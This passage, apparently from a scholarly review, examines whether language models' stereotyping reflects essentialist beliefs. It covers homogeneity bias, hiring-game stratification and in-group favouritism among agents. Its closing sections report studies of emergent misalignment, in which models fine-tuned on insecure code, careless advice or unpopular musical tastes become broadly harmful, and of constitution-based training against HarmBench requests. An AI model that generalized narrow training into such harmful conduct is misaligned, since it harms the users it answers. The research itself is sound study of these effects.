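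BERT could be responsible too, if it had learned to represent texts about minorities as more alike than they are. To avoid this problem, Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, asked for answers so short that they could simply count them. GPT-4 filled in what a named American was playing, eating, reading and so on, for eighteen activities. The researchers used fifteen first names for each of the eight groups and collected fifty answers per name. They measured variety by the probability of differentiation, the chance that two answers picked at random will differ:

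*P*<sub>d</sub> = 1 − Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>²

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that name the *i*th sport, food or book. If five of ten answers are basketball, three are tennis and two are soccer, *P*<sub>d</sub> is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. If nine are basketball and one is tennis, *P*<sub>d</sub> is 0.18.

GPT-4 did not consistently give more varied answers for White names. The average variety of its answers across the activities was 0.51 for White names, 0.54 for Black names, 0.53 for Hispanic names and 0.50 for Asian names. It gave White names a slightly wider range of sports than Black names (0.72 against 0.67) but a much narrower range of ways to get to work (0.13 against 0.40). When Lee and Lai changed "person" to "individual" in the prompts, only 7 of 72 comparisons between groups passed their test for replication, where they would have expected about 60. They conclude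 that homogeneity bias is brittle, and that the earlier finding may have come from models like BERT.

The replication test probably makes the bias look more brittle than it is. The uncertainty ranges for the sports figures overlap widely, at 0.57 to 0.75 for Black names and 0.64 to 0.79 for White names. The ranges in the replication test are much narrower, apparently because the calculation treats 1,000 random resamplings of the data as 1,000 separate observations. Ranges that narrow could make many comparisons fail by chance. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's short answers show no consistent racial difference than that changing one word reverses real differences.

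This result is compatible with the earlier one. A question about commuting fixes the topic, but a model asked for a story can choose its own, and its stories about a group might be more uniform because it keeps choosing the same topics. Lee and Lai partly tested this explanation with broader prompts. GPT-4 then gave consistently more varied answers for men than for women, but its answers still showed no consistent difference by race.

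Some later results for longer texts do show differences. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models describe themselves as members of various groups. Descriptions of nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters were less varied and used more words that set their group apart, while those of male characters were among the most varied. Essentialist beliefs could produce this pattern, but so could training text that contains little about nonbinary people beyond their gender.

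### Group differences that people don't show

A model can also make two groups look more different from each other than they are. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) looked for this using four inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no agreed meaning. They asked 300 people to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind when looking at some of the pictures. Other people predicted how members of two groups, such as men and women, would answer. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks, and for the first task the researchers told the models which group they belonged to.

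The researchers then had a language model guess, from the words alone, which group each set of answers came from or was about. If the groups' answers don't differ, the model should be right about 50 percent of the time. The table gives the results of GPT-4o mini's guesses for three of the five pairs of groups.

| Answers from | Task | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | City or country person |
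|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | own associations | 49% | 54% | 51% |
| People | predicting each group's | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | answering as a member | 51% | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | predicting each group's | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama | answering as a member | 64% | 60% | 73% |
| Llama | predicting each group's | 79% | 90% | 95% |

People's own associations barely depended on their group. When people predicted the associations of others, they exaggerated the differences between groups, and the models exaggerated them much more. The content of the models' predictions also had little to do with what people or the models answered in the first task. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the differences the models predicted "stereotype hallucination".

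Before the predictions, the researchers falsely told both people and models that research had found significant differences between the groups, so anyone who believed this would try to supply some. This doesn't explain why the models produced larger differences than people, but the models' lack of variety might. Suppose that, according to a model, country people are slightly more likely to see a tree in a picture, and city people a window. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will answer "tree" every time for one group and "window" every time for the other, making the groups perfectly distinguishable. Three hundred people who expected the same slight difference would give hundreds of different answers, and the groups would be much harder to tell apart.

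The models' answers varied less than people's in every condition, and more information about individuals helped only a little. Zhao and colleagues put one person's answers to three pictures in GPT-4o mini's prompt, with no further training, and asked it to predict that person's answers to a fourth. Its predictions still varied less than real answers did, but they hardly differed between groups. The test therefore shows that the lack of variety persists but doesn't show that the stereotypes do, although the study's abstract presents it as evidence that they persist after fine-tuning on people's answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a similar result from nineteen preregistered studies, in which simulated copies of real people, built from detailed data about them, still varied less than the people did.

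The models' answers differed greatly between groups when a question asked them to contrast two groups. They answered mostly the same way as a man or a woman, although they did answer differently as introverts and extroverts. If the models believed that men and women naturally see things differently, their answers should have differed in both settings. This pattern suggests that, when asked for a contrast, they were producing a typical answer for each label.

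Newer models also exaggerate differences between groups in surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had Claude and Llama models answer survey questions as people with particular demographic traits. The traits determined the models' answers much more than they determine real people's. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested its predictions against new survey data. Its simulated people also agreed with each other more than real people did. The simulations correctly predicted many differences between groups, but they predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than White respondents. The real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

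The mistake about windows probably doesn't reflect a belief about anyone's nature. Someone who expected such a difference would more likely attribute it to housing, street noise or air conditioning. A model can therefore overestimate the difference between two groups while attributing it to structural causes, or without having any explanation for it.

### Punctual Germans and Germans who hate mice

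How people describe behaviour can reveal what they expect of a group. Someone who expects Germans to be punctual may write that a German "is punctual" but that an Italian "arrived at nine". The first description is more abstract and makes punctuality sound like a lasting trait. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) links such abstract wording to essentialism because it presents behaviour as characteristic of a category and leaves out the situation.

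Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested six Llama and Qwen models for the same habit. They collected stereotypes that Reddit users had said were true of themselves, such as being German and always on time. The models then wrote short texts about a German who is always on time, one who is not always on time, and one with a random trait, such as hating mice. The researchers scored how concrete and specific the words were and counted negations. If the models wrote like people who hold the stereotype, the punctual German should have received the most abstract description.

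The descriptions were about equally abstract in all three cases. On a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, the Llama models averaged 3.06, the Qwen models 2.92 and the Reddit comments 3.35. Some differences between the punctual and unpunctual versions were statistically reliable but very small. Telling a model to write as a socialist, a conservative or a member of a particular generation also changed little. Models playing a millennial and models playing a baby boomer described millennials in much the same way, whereas people usually write less abstractly about their own group.

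Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are abstract enough to convey stereotypes. But if a model describes a German who hates mice just as abstractly as a punctual German, the abstract wording can't be evidence that the model associates Germans with punctuality. It looks more like the model's general style. The Reddit comments are also a poor standard for comparison, because people wrote them about themselves rather than about someone else.

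The content of the texts is better evidence of stereotyping. The researchers read 720 texts from the two largest models and found recurring themes, such as resilience to hardship in descriptions of marginalized groups. GPT-3.5 had also written about hardship more often when its subjects belonged to minorities. People often write such stories about these groups, so a model could have learned the theme without learning what causes the hardship or the resilience.

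### Why a model can deny essences and still write uniform portraits

A model gives a view of a whole group when it answers a questionnaire, but describes only one example when it writes a story. It could correctly estimate that 40 percent of a group's members work in the most common job and still give that job to the main character every time, so its stories would show no variation in jobs even though its estimate did.

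The same tendency can turn a small difference between two groups into a large one. Suppose the training text describes four kinds of character in each group, in the shares shown below, and the model favours the more common kinds. We can represent this by cubing each share and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| | Shares in the training text | *P*<sub>d</sub> | Shares in the model's stories | *P*<sub>d</sub> |
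|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.70 | 64%, 27%, 8%, 1% | 0.51 |
| Group B | 28%, 26%, 24%, 22% | 0.75 | 34%, 27%, 22%, 17% | 0.73 |

Members of the two groups vary almost equally in the training text, but group A's members are much more alike in the stories. The model applied the same rule to both groups, and the rule includes nothing about what their members are like by nature.

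Language models tend to favour typical text. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes this as mode collapse, in which a model writes too much of what is most common in its training data and drops or distorts the rest. Some evidence suggests that models have learned more about the variety within a group than their portrayals of its members show. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a finding by Meister and colleagues that models are better at describing the range of opinions in a group than at reproducing that range when they answer as its members.

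Later training may widen the gap between a model's answers to questions about groups and the stories it writes about them. Companies train chatbots to reject claims that some races are naturally inferior. This could easily change a model's answers to a questionnaire about race without making its stories more varied, and might even make them less varied. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that the general training developers give models after pretraining worsens the flattening of groups.

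Wyer and colleagues' completions fit this explanation. The five largest topics covered 17 percent of GPT-2's completions about women and 44 percent of GPT-4's. For men, the share rose from 14 to 40 percent. The number of topics for women, as a percentage of the number for men, fell from 91 to 58, then rose to 89 with GPT-5. So the text became more typical for both genders, and more so for women, as it did for group A. But much else changed between GPT-2 and GPT-4, including the training data, so we can't be sure that later training was the cause.

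Even if a model prefers typical text, which portraits of a group are typical depends on what people have written. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes research by Wang and others in which models answering as members of a group gave outsiders' views of the group more often than members' own views. *StereoTales* (2026) examined stereotypes in stories by 23 models in ten languages, and found that most of the stereotypes were either common to many languages or limited to a few. We would expect a model with a single view of a group's nature to express that view in every language. Stereotypes that appear in only a few languages look more like a record of what people write in them.

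Researchers could separate these explanations by asking one current model how natural a group is, having it estimate what share of the members do each of several jobs, and collecting a hundred portraits of members in separate conversations. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a similar design for sexism, comparing models' questionnaire answers with the reference letters they write. If the jobs in the portraits varied much less than the model's own estimates, the uniformity would come from how it writes. If the estimates were also too narrow, the model would have a mistaken picture of the group. Researchers would still need to ask questions about birth and causes to find out whether the model attributes the likeness to the members' nature.

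## Group bias in models without a belief in essences

Suppose you move to a town with four bakeries. The first one you try sells good bread, so you keep going back, and a year later you tell a friend that it is the best in town. You know little about the other three because you stopped looking once you found one you liked, and you have no theory about what makes a bakery good. People can form false beliefs about social groups in a similar way. If language models do too, some of their stereotypes may arise without any belief that groups have hidden natures.

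### Exploring and exploiting

Every loaf you buy tells you something about the bakery. On each trip, you can either exploit what you have learned by going back to the bakery you know, or explore by trying another, risking a bad loaf for the chance of finding something better.

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) studies this trade-off with a game set in the fictional Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, a player chooses someone to help with a small business and earns a point if that person helps. The candidates come from four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In the main version, members of every group help 90 percent of the time, but the players don't know this.

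A player who starts with no idea how helpful each group is can reuse the formula for what listeners learn from sentences about Zarpies, counting successes instead of generics and failures instead of specific sentences. The estimated chance that a group's next member will help is then (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2). Suppose the player always chooses the group with the highest estimate, and picks at random when groups are tied. A game could begin like this:

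| Round | Chosen | Result | Tufas | Wekis | Aimas and Rekus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | Weki | fails | .50 | .33 | .50 |
| 2 | Tufa | helps | .67 | .33 | .50 |
| 3 | Tufa | helps | .75 | .33 | .50 |
| 4 | Tufa | fails | .60 | .33 | .50 |
| 5 | Tufa | helps | .67 | .33 | .50 |

After round 4, one Tufa and one Weki have failed to help, yet the player rates Tufas almost twice as highly. Two helpful Wekis would raise the estimate for Wekis to .60, but the player will probably never choose another one. This mistake hurts the Wekis, but the player can't see it in the score, because Tufas help 90 percent of the time and the player would earn no more by switching.

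This player never explores on purpose, but one that does can also end up with a false belief. Bai and colleagues modelled players with Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each group with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. That chance starts at 25 percent for each group. If the first group chosen helps every time, its chance rises to 40 percent after one success, 50 after two and 57 after three. In 50 simulated games, the method mostly settled on one group and rated it above the others.

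People did the same in an experiment with 399 online workers. Those who chose their own helpers picked their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite 5 times. They estimated that members of their favourite group would help 86 times out of 100, and members of the group they rated lowest 42 times. For other players, the program chose ten helpers from each group, and these players' average estimates ranged only from 93 to 76. The averages seem to rank each person's own estimates from highest to lowest, which produces some spread by chance, so the difference between the two conditions matters more than the spread in either one.

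A second experiment, with 2,005 people, found a smaller difference in the same direction. People who only watched another player's choices and results perceived slightly larger false differences than people who chose for themselves. Bai and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to the lopsided sample of people that players met rather than to a sense of control.

### Language models as hiring consultants

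Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a version of the game in which they advise the mayor of Toma City on hiring. In each of 40 rounds, one job is open and one person from each group applies. There are four types of job, and examples include doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. The model recommends one applicant and then learns whether that person was a good fit. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success at every job.

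The main measure is a stratification index, which shows how far each group ends up in its own type of job. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of a group's hires that are in job type *j*, then

index = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>)

The index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 2 if they are all in one type. Random hiring scores .25 instead of 0 because forty hires are rarely spread perfectly evenly.

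| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | .25 |
| People | .84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each choice | .89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The leading models' index averaged 1.39, about 65 percent above people's. Within each family, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a common test of bias about real social groups, also tended to stratify more in this game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results, and so stop exploring sooner. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the trend may not have continued in later ones.

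A July 2026 article in Tech Brew describes a model that avoided hiring people from one group as doctors after a single hire from that group did not make a good doctor, and gave them jobs as janitors instead. The same thing happens to the Wekis in round 1, except that the model in the article's example also gave the group a different job. The prompt's statement that jobs "may require different kinds of skills" may have encouraged this, because it suggests that some groups could suit some jobs better.

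The bias could come from associations the models already had between names like "Weki" and certain jobs, rather than from early results. To check this, Wu and colleagues had five models make 400 separate hires each, with no results to learn from. The index ranged from .03 to .23. They compared this with the .25 for random hiring, but that figure is for 40 hires, and chance produces much less unevenness over 400. If a model hired from each group about equally often, random choice would give an index of only about .02. The .23 came from Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly, and in that condition its pairings of groups with jobs also varied less from game to game than any other model's. Some of its high score may therefore come from associations it already had. For most of the other models, the pairings varied a lot between games, as they would if each game's early results determined them.

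When Wu and colleagues used real groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants) and jobs that people stereotypically associate with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stratified about as much as before, but paired groups with jobs in similar ways each time. The models had probably learned these pairings from text. An employer who looked only at how unequal the hiring was could not tell whether the model already had a stereotype or had just formed it.

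### What made the models explore

Letting models reason before answering usually reduced stratification a little. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, made a reliable difference for only one of the four models tested. When Wu and colleagues then set every applicant's chance of success to only 10 percent, most choices failed and the models tried more alternatives. Llama 4 Maverick's stratification index fell to .31 when it reasoned first, but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. When the success rates instead matched GPT-4o's estimates of how many people could do each job, GPT-4o's index was .82 when it answered directly and .60 when it reasoned first.

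Another experiment is more informative about essentialism. The models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities, sometimes with extra facts about each person. Giving the person's age lowered the index by .43 on average, giving their education lowered it by .59, and giving both lowered it by .70. Giving hair colour and the shape of a tattoo together lowered it by .42. If the models believed that an ethnic group's nature suits its members to certain places, they should have kept relying on ethnicity when they were also given each person's education. Most relied on it much less, although Gemini and Claude still had an index of about .7. Part of the drop may have occurred because any added detail makes a new applicant harder to match to earlier ones.

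A bonus for variety reduced stratification the most. A model earned an extra point for its first hire from a group into a type of job, half a point for the next, a third for the one after, and so on. Except for Gemini, almost all the models then stratified less than random hiring would. Asking them to be fair, or telling them that the city values diversity, worked less well. The bonus results show that models can explore when rewarded for it, but not that their beliefs about any group changed. The bonus also reduced the number of successful hires in a version where each group really was better at one type of job.

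### Would more evidence correct the mistake?

An essentialist and a hirer with too little data can make the same choices in this game. Someone who decides after one failure that Wekis are naturally unsuited to medicine will hire no more Weki doctors, and neither will the player in the table, who has too little data. But the player should drop the false belief after seeing enough Weki doctors do well, while an essentialist should be slower to drop it and may explain a good Weki doctor as an exception. The essentialist should also keep judging individuals by their category when facts about them conflict with it.

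In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, more evidence didn't seem to help models identify which group was best at each type of job. They gave each group a different success rate at each type, from 75 to 90 percent, and afterwards asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each. The models were right 26.3 percent of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2 percent after 80, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

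This seems to count against the idea that the models only lacked data, but the task was very hard. In 80 rounds, a hirer who explored evenly would see each group try each type of job five times. A hirer who then named the group with the best record would be right only about 39 percent of the time. The models also chose whom to hire in the extra rounds, so they may have learned more about groups they already favoured and little about the rest. A fairer test would show them the same number of results for every group, as Bai and colleagues did with some of their human players. Those players still saw differences that didn't exist, but much smaller ones, as we would expect if a lack of data caused most of the bias.

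### When favouritism has a price

We can see how models handle a conflict between a person and a category only if they know something about individuals. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports an experiment in which they do, based on the minimal-group experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971. In those experiments, researchers divide people into groups arbitrarily and test whether they favour their own group when sharing out money or points.

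Earlier versions for language models let agents favour their own group without giving up any points themselves. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), for example, 64 AI agents belonged to two groups. Each agent chose one of thirteen ways to divide points between two others, and got none itself. The agents favoured their own group when the other group was also made up of AI agents, but not when the researchers described it as human. Wang and colleagues call the bias intrinsic and think a learned norm about treating humans well suppresses it.

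Chen compared this kind of choice, in which the agent receives nothing either way, with one in which it could keep some or all of its ten points. The experiment covered fifteen OpenAI models and, for the main tests, three Claude models. Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a clear label effect. When they knew only that one recipient belonged to their own group, such as "Blue", their median bias was about 6 points if they could not keep any points and about 2 if they could. Even deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" made agents much less likely to give one recipient everything. Three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed no bias when they could not keep points, splitting them evenly between the recipients.

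The fall in bias from 6 points to 2 somewhat overstates the change, because an agent that keeps points has fewer left to give unequally. In one variant, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6 points. That is equivalent to splitting the other six points about 4.3 to 1.7, with 72 percent going to the agent's own group. When giving takes no points from the agent, a bias of 6 points means a share of 80 percent. A label can still affect the division when agents can keep points, but the version where giving takes nothing from them is a poor measure of how strongly a model prefers its own group.

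The behaviour agents had seen from their groups mattered more. Before the test decisions, eight agents in two groups played ten rounds in which they shared points with each other. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, this history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, and the effect extended to strangers with the same label. Agents with a history also kept far fewer points, which left more room for favouritism. On some smaller models, rewording the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history.

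### A stingy teammate and a generous outsider

Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones to find out what agents learn from the history. The table shows average favouritism for five of the eighteen models, in points out of ten, when the test prompt didn't repeat the group labels. Positive numbers mean the agent favoured its own group.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy teammate, generous outsider |
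|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All eighteen models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen and have no fixed preference for their own group. We would expect this reversal from a learner that follows the evidence, even if the evidence is only ten rounds of a game, but not from someone who thought their own group was better by nature.

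The last column shows the results when individuals behaved differently from their groups. Each group still generally favoured its own members, but one teammate had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, while one outsider had given 8 to 10. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider. The four smallest gave more to the stingy teammate, as an essentialist account predicts. But small models may also do this because they fail to track who gave what and fall back on the simpler pattern that groups favour their own members.

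The count of eleven holds only when the test prompt omits the group labels. When the prompt showed them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly favoured the stingy teammate, by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The models had the same facts about both individuals with or without the labels, so a visible label can still outweigh a personal record in a mid-sized model. The question was also whom to reward, and an agent could reward the outsider's generosity without changing its view of outsiders. Asking the agent to predict how generous each of the two would be to someone new would better test its beliefs.

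Chen also scripted a scandal in which one member of the agent's group was caught cheating. With 14 of 15 models, the cheat then got almost nothing, while favouritism towards uninvolved members of the group changed by less than a point. But the model in Tech Brew's example became biased against a whole group after one doctor failed. This difference may arise because every applicant in Toma City is new and identified to the model only by group, while Chen's agents have names and records. If so, models rely on the category mainly when they have little other information, which also fits the smaller role of ethnicity once they were given a refugee's education.

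This is a reason to doubt that essentialism explains the hiring results, but the scandal doesn't rule it out, because an essentialist who dismissed the cheat as atypical would also treat the rest of the group as before. To distinguish essentialism from ordinary learning, researchers would have to ask the agent why the member cheated and whether the cheat is a real member of the group. Neither Chen nor Wu and colleagues measured how models explain exceptions or whether they treat a group's traits as inborn.

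The two studies also used different kinds of group. The residents of Toma City come from four "ancestral villages", which suggests descent, while Chen's agents belong to teams with names like Blue and Gold. People seldom essentialize a team that anyone can join. After Chen's scripts moved agents to a new team, the agents favoured strangers from that team over strangers from the old one on 14 of 15 models, as a person might reasonably do.

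Researchers could combine the two studies by running the hiring game twice with the same results, once with groups based on ancestry and once with groups based on the bus route people take to work. They could then show the model an equal number of successes for every group and ask whether a Weki baby raised by Tufas would make a good doctor. A model that essentializes should be slower to revise its view of the ancestry groups than of the bus-route groups. If a model sorted people into jobs just as strongly by bus route as by ancestry, and corrected itself just as quickly in both versions, a belief about ancestry would not help explain its bias.

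## Whether moral lessons spread through character or through correlated features

A model that stops exploring too early can sort people into jobs much as an essentialist would, without any belief about their natures. We could similarly misread how the effects of narrow moral training spread. When a model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice becomes broadly harmful, it seems to have inferred a bad character from bad conduct, but other explanations predict much of the same behaviour.

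Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on careless tax advice, and the chatbot then gives cruel answers to people who ask about their marriages. The model may have inferred that the Assistant is someone who doesn't care what happens to users, as the persona selection model suggests. Alternatively, the internal features that produce bad tax advice may also contribute to bad marriage advice, so strengthening them through training on tax questions also changes the answers about marriage. Or the training may have damaged the model's ability to keep characters apart, so that the helpful Assistant now blends with the unpleasant people in its training data.

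| Explanations compared | A test that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Inferred character or shared features | Keep the bad answers the same but give a different reason for them. If the model infers character, the spread should depend on the reason. If features are shared, it should depend on how closely a new question resembles the training examples. |
| Inferred character or damage | Ask the model to play someone other than the Assistant. A new character for the Assistant should leave the other role alone, while damage should make that role erratic too. |
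| Shared features or damage | Ask the same question ten times. Stronger features should push the answers steadily in one direction, while damage should make them vary. |

The character and correlated-feature explanations can overlap. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which may be how the model represents a kind of character. The explanations compete only if the shared features group conduct by something other than who would do it, such as the format of an answer or a general sense that the answer is bad.

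### Good conduct spreads too

Most experiments on this question taught models something bad. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught them something good and measured how far it spread. They call this spread emergent alignment. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, to follow instructions without any safety training. On 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, the resulting model gave harmful answers 92.1 percent of the time.

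They then wrote four constitutions, each with ten principles. Under the consequentialist constitution, the assistant should judge acts by their outcomes. The deontological one forbids some acts whatever the outcome, and the virtuous one calls for good judgment and integrity. The subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. Under it, the assistant should leave ultimate goals to humans and find its own good in serving them.

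A larger model used each constitution to criticize and rewrite the obliging model's answers. For example, the original answer to a prompt about how to ruin a coworker's reputation listed dozens of ways. All four rewritten answers were refusals, but they gave different reasons. The consequentialist answer cited the pain it would cause the coworker and the trust the team would lose, while the deontological answer cited the coworker's dignity and rights.

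For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained one model on 500 rewritten answers about many kinds of harm, another on 500 about harassment and a third on 500 about illegal acts. Each model's training data also included 500 ordinary helpful answers. The researchers wanted to test the harassment and illegal-acts models on a kind of harm missing from each one's training, so they removed anything about chemical or biological weapons from the harassment examples and checked that the illegal-acts examples contained no misinformation. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers on HarmBench.

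| Constitution | Trained on many harms | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the worst narrow model, the subordinate one trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the model it came from. But the models trained on harassment still gave harmful answers to 32 to 44 percent of requests about chemical and biological harm, compared with 5 to 14 percent for the models trained on illegal acts. Similarity to the training examples seems to matter, since asking for help with a weapon is more like asking for help with a crime than asking for help with bullying.

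This result alone is weak evidence for the character explanation. The rewritten answers taught the models to turn down harmful requests, so the models could have learned to refuse anything that sounds harmful, regardless of the Assistant's character. Comparing them with a model trained on plain refusals that gave no ethical reasons would have shown how much the constitutions contributed.

### One good assistant or four

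Del Pinal and colleagues call a lesson projectable if it extends as expected to cases unlike those in training. They take the idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why some observations support predictions and others don't. For example, if one piece of copper conducts electricity, we expect other pieces to conduct it too, but we don't expect every man in a room to be a third son because one of them is.

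An essentialist might explain the difference by saying that pieces of copper share a nature and men in a room don't. Goodman's own answer was that we extend terms people have already used in many predictions, which he called entrenched terms. Del Pinal and colleagues similarly suggest that a moral lesson should extend further, and more predictably, in a model if the pretraining text already contains a well-developed version of the outlook behind it. This explanation doesn't require essences either, since a model could learn consequentialism from text as a set of opinions that usually go together.

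Refusal rates can't show whether the four constitutions taught four outlooks or strengthened a single "good assistant", so the researchers asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements. Of these, 100 were about deontology, 100 about utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism), 100 about virtue ethics, and 60 about deferring to authority. Some statements in each group expressed the outlook and others opposed it, and the researchers counted how often a model's answers matched the outlook. If training had only strengthened a single good assistant, all four models should have changed their opinions in the same direction.

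| Model | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63% | 61% | 93% | 57% |
| Consequentialist | 32% | 84% | 76% | 38% |
| Deontological | 96% | 35% | 89% | 53% |
| Virtuous | 65% | 47% | 95% | 47% |
| Subordinate | 79% | 60% | 89% | 68% |

The table gives the results for the models trained on harassment. The consequentialist and deontological models' training began from the same requests, but the models moved in opposite directions on both deontology and utilitarianism, which a single category of "good assistant" can't explain.

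The researchers also measured how far each model moved towards its own outlook compared with the other three:

*V* = own shift − average of the other three shifts

The consequentialist model in the table moved 23 points towards utilitarianism. Its other three shifts were −31, −17 and −18, which average −22, so *V* is 45. The average *V* across the two narrow versions of each model was 37.5 for the deontological constitution and 33.9 for the consequentialist one, but only 3.7 for the subordinate and 3.4 for the virtuous.

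The evidence for distinct outlooks therefore comes mainly from two of the four constitutions. The virtuous models agreed with virtue ethics 93 percent of the time on average, as did the model before any safety training. The subordinate model's rise on deference in the table is seven of 60 statements, which could easily be chance. Its counterpart trained on many harms mostly hedged, agreeing with 33 percent of the statements about deference and disagreeing with 5 percent.

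Even the two clear cases could be explained by vocabulary, because the training answers used each theory's terms. The deontological answers mentioned inviolable dignity and norms that hold whatever the outcome, and so do many of the statements about deontology. A model that had only learned to favour such phrases would agree with those statements. One could test this by describing a choice in plain words, such as whether to break a promise to one friend to help two strangers, and asking each model what it would do.

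How well an ethical outlook generalizes seems to depend on the examples used to teach it. The consequentialist model was the safest of the four after training on harassment but third safest after training on illegal acts. Results from two narrow categories are not enough to rank ethical theories.

Developers also expect narrow lessons to affect character. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, gives the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. Anthropic fears that if Claude had to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, Claude could come to see itself as the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. This concern is the company's reason for preferring judgment to rigid rules in many cases, but it isn't experimental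 evidence. Researchers could test it by training a model on that rule alone and checking whether the model also became more self-protective in other situations, such as when someone asked it to admit a mistake.

### Out-of-tune recorder solos

Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on harmless opinions about music can make it harmful, which shouldn't happen if models infer moral character from moral conduct. Models that had already become misaligned tended to prefer art and music that most people dislike, so Woodruff tested the reverse by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about taste in which the assistant expressed unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. On the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, an average of 15.9 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were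 misaligned.

Liking recorder solos harms nobody, and the users had asked for the assistant's opinion. Training on popular preferences, expressed just as strongly, caused notably less misalignment, so the effect depends on which preferences the assistant has, not just on its having some. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length, and the main result also held for an open Qwen model.

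A purely moral version of the character view has trouble explaining this, but a broader version could explain it. A person who tells everyone they love terrible music may be trying to provoke a reaction, and people who enjoy provoking others also say cruel things for effect. Readers of Woodruff's post suggested this explanation and a simpler one, that the model had learned to give unpopular answers. Most people dislike both tyranny and bad recorder playing, so a model that favours whatever is unpopular would sometimes praise tyrants.

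One reader proposed having the assistant express the same tastes with embarrassment. Someone who is embarrassed to like a bad band probably isn't trying to shock anyone, so misalignment should fall if the model is inferring a provocative character. If it has only learned to favour unpopular things, embarrassment should make little difference. Another suggestion was to test the model on opinions that are unpopular but decent, where the two explanations predict different answers.

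### Which questions bring out the harm

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalization from similar examples. Before fine-tuning a model, they tried to predict which questions would bring out harmful answers. For each of 822 user questions, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training questions. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

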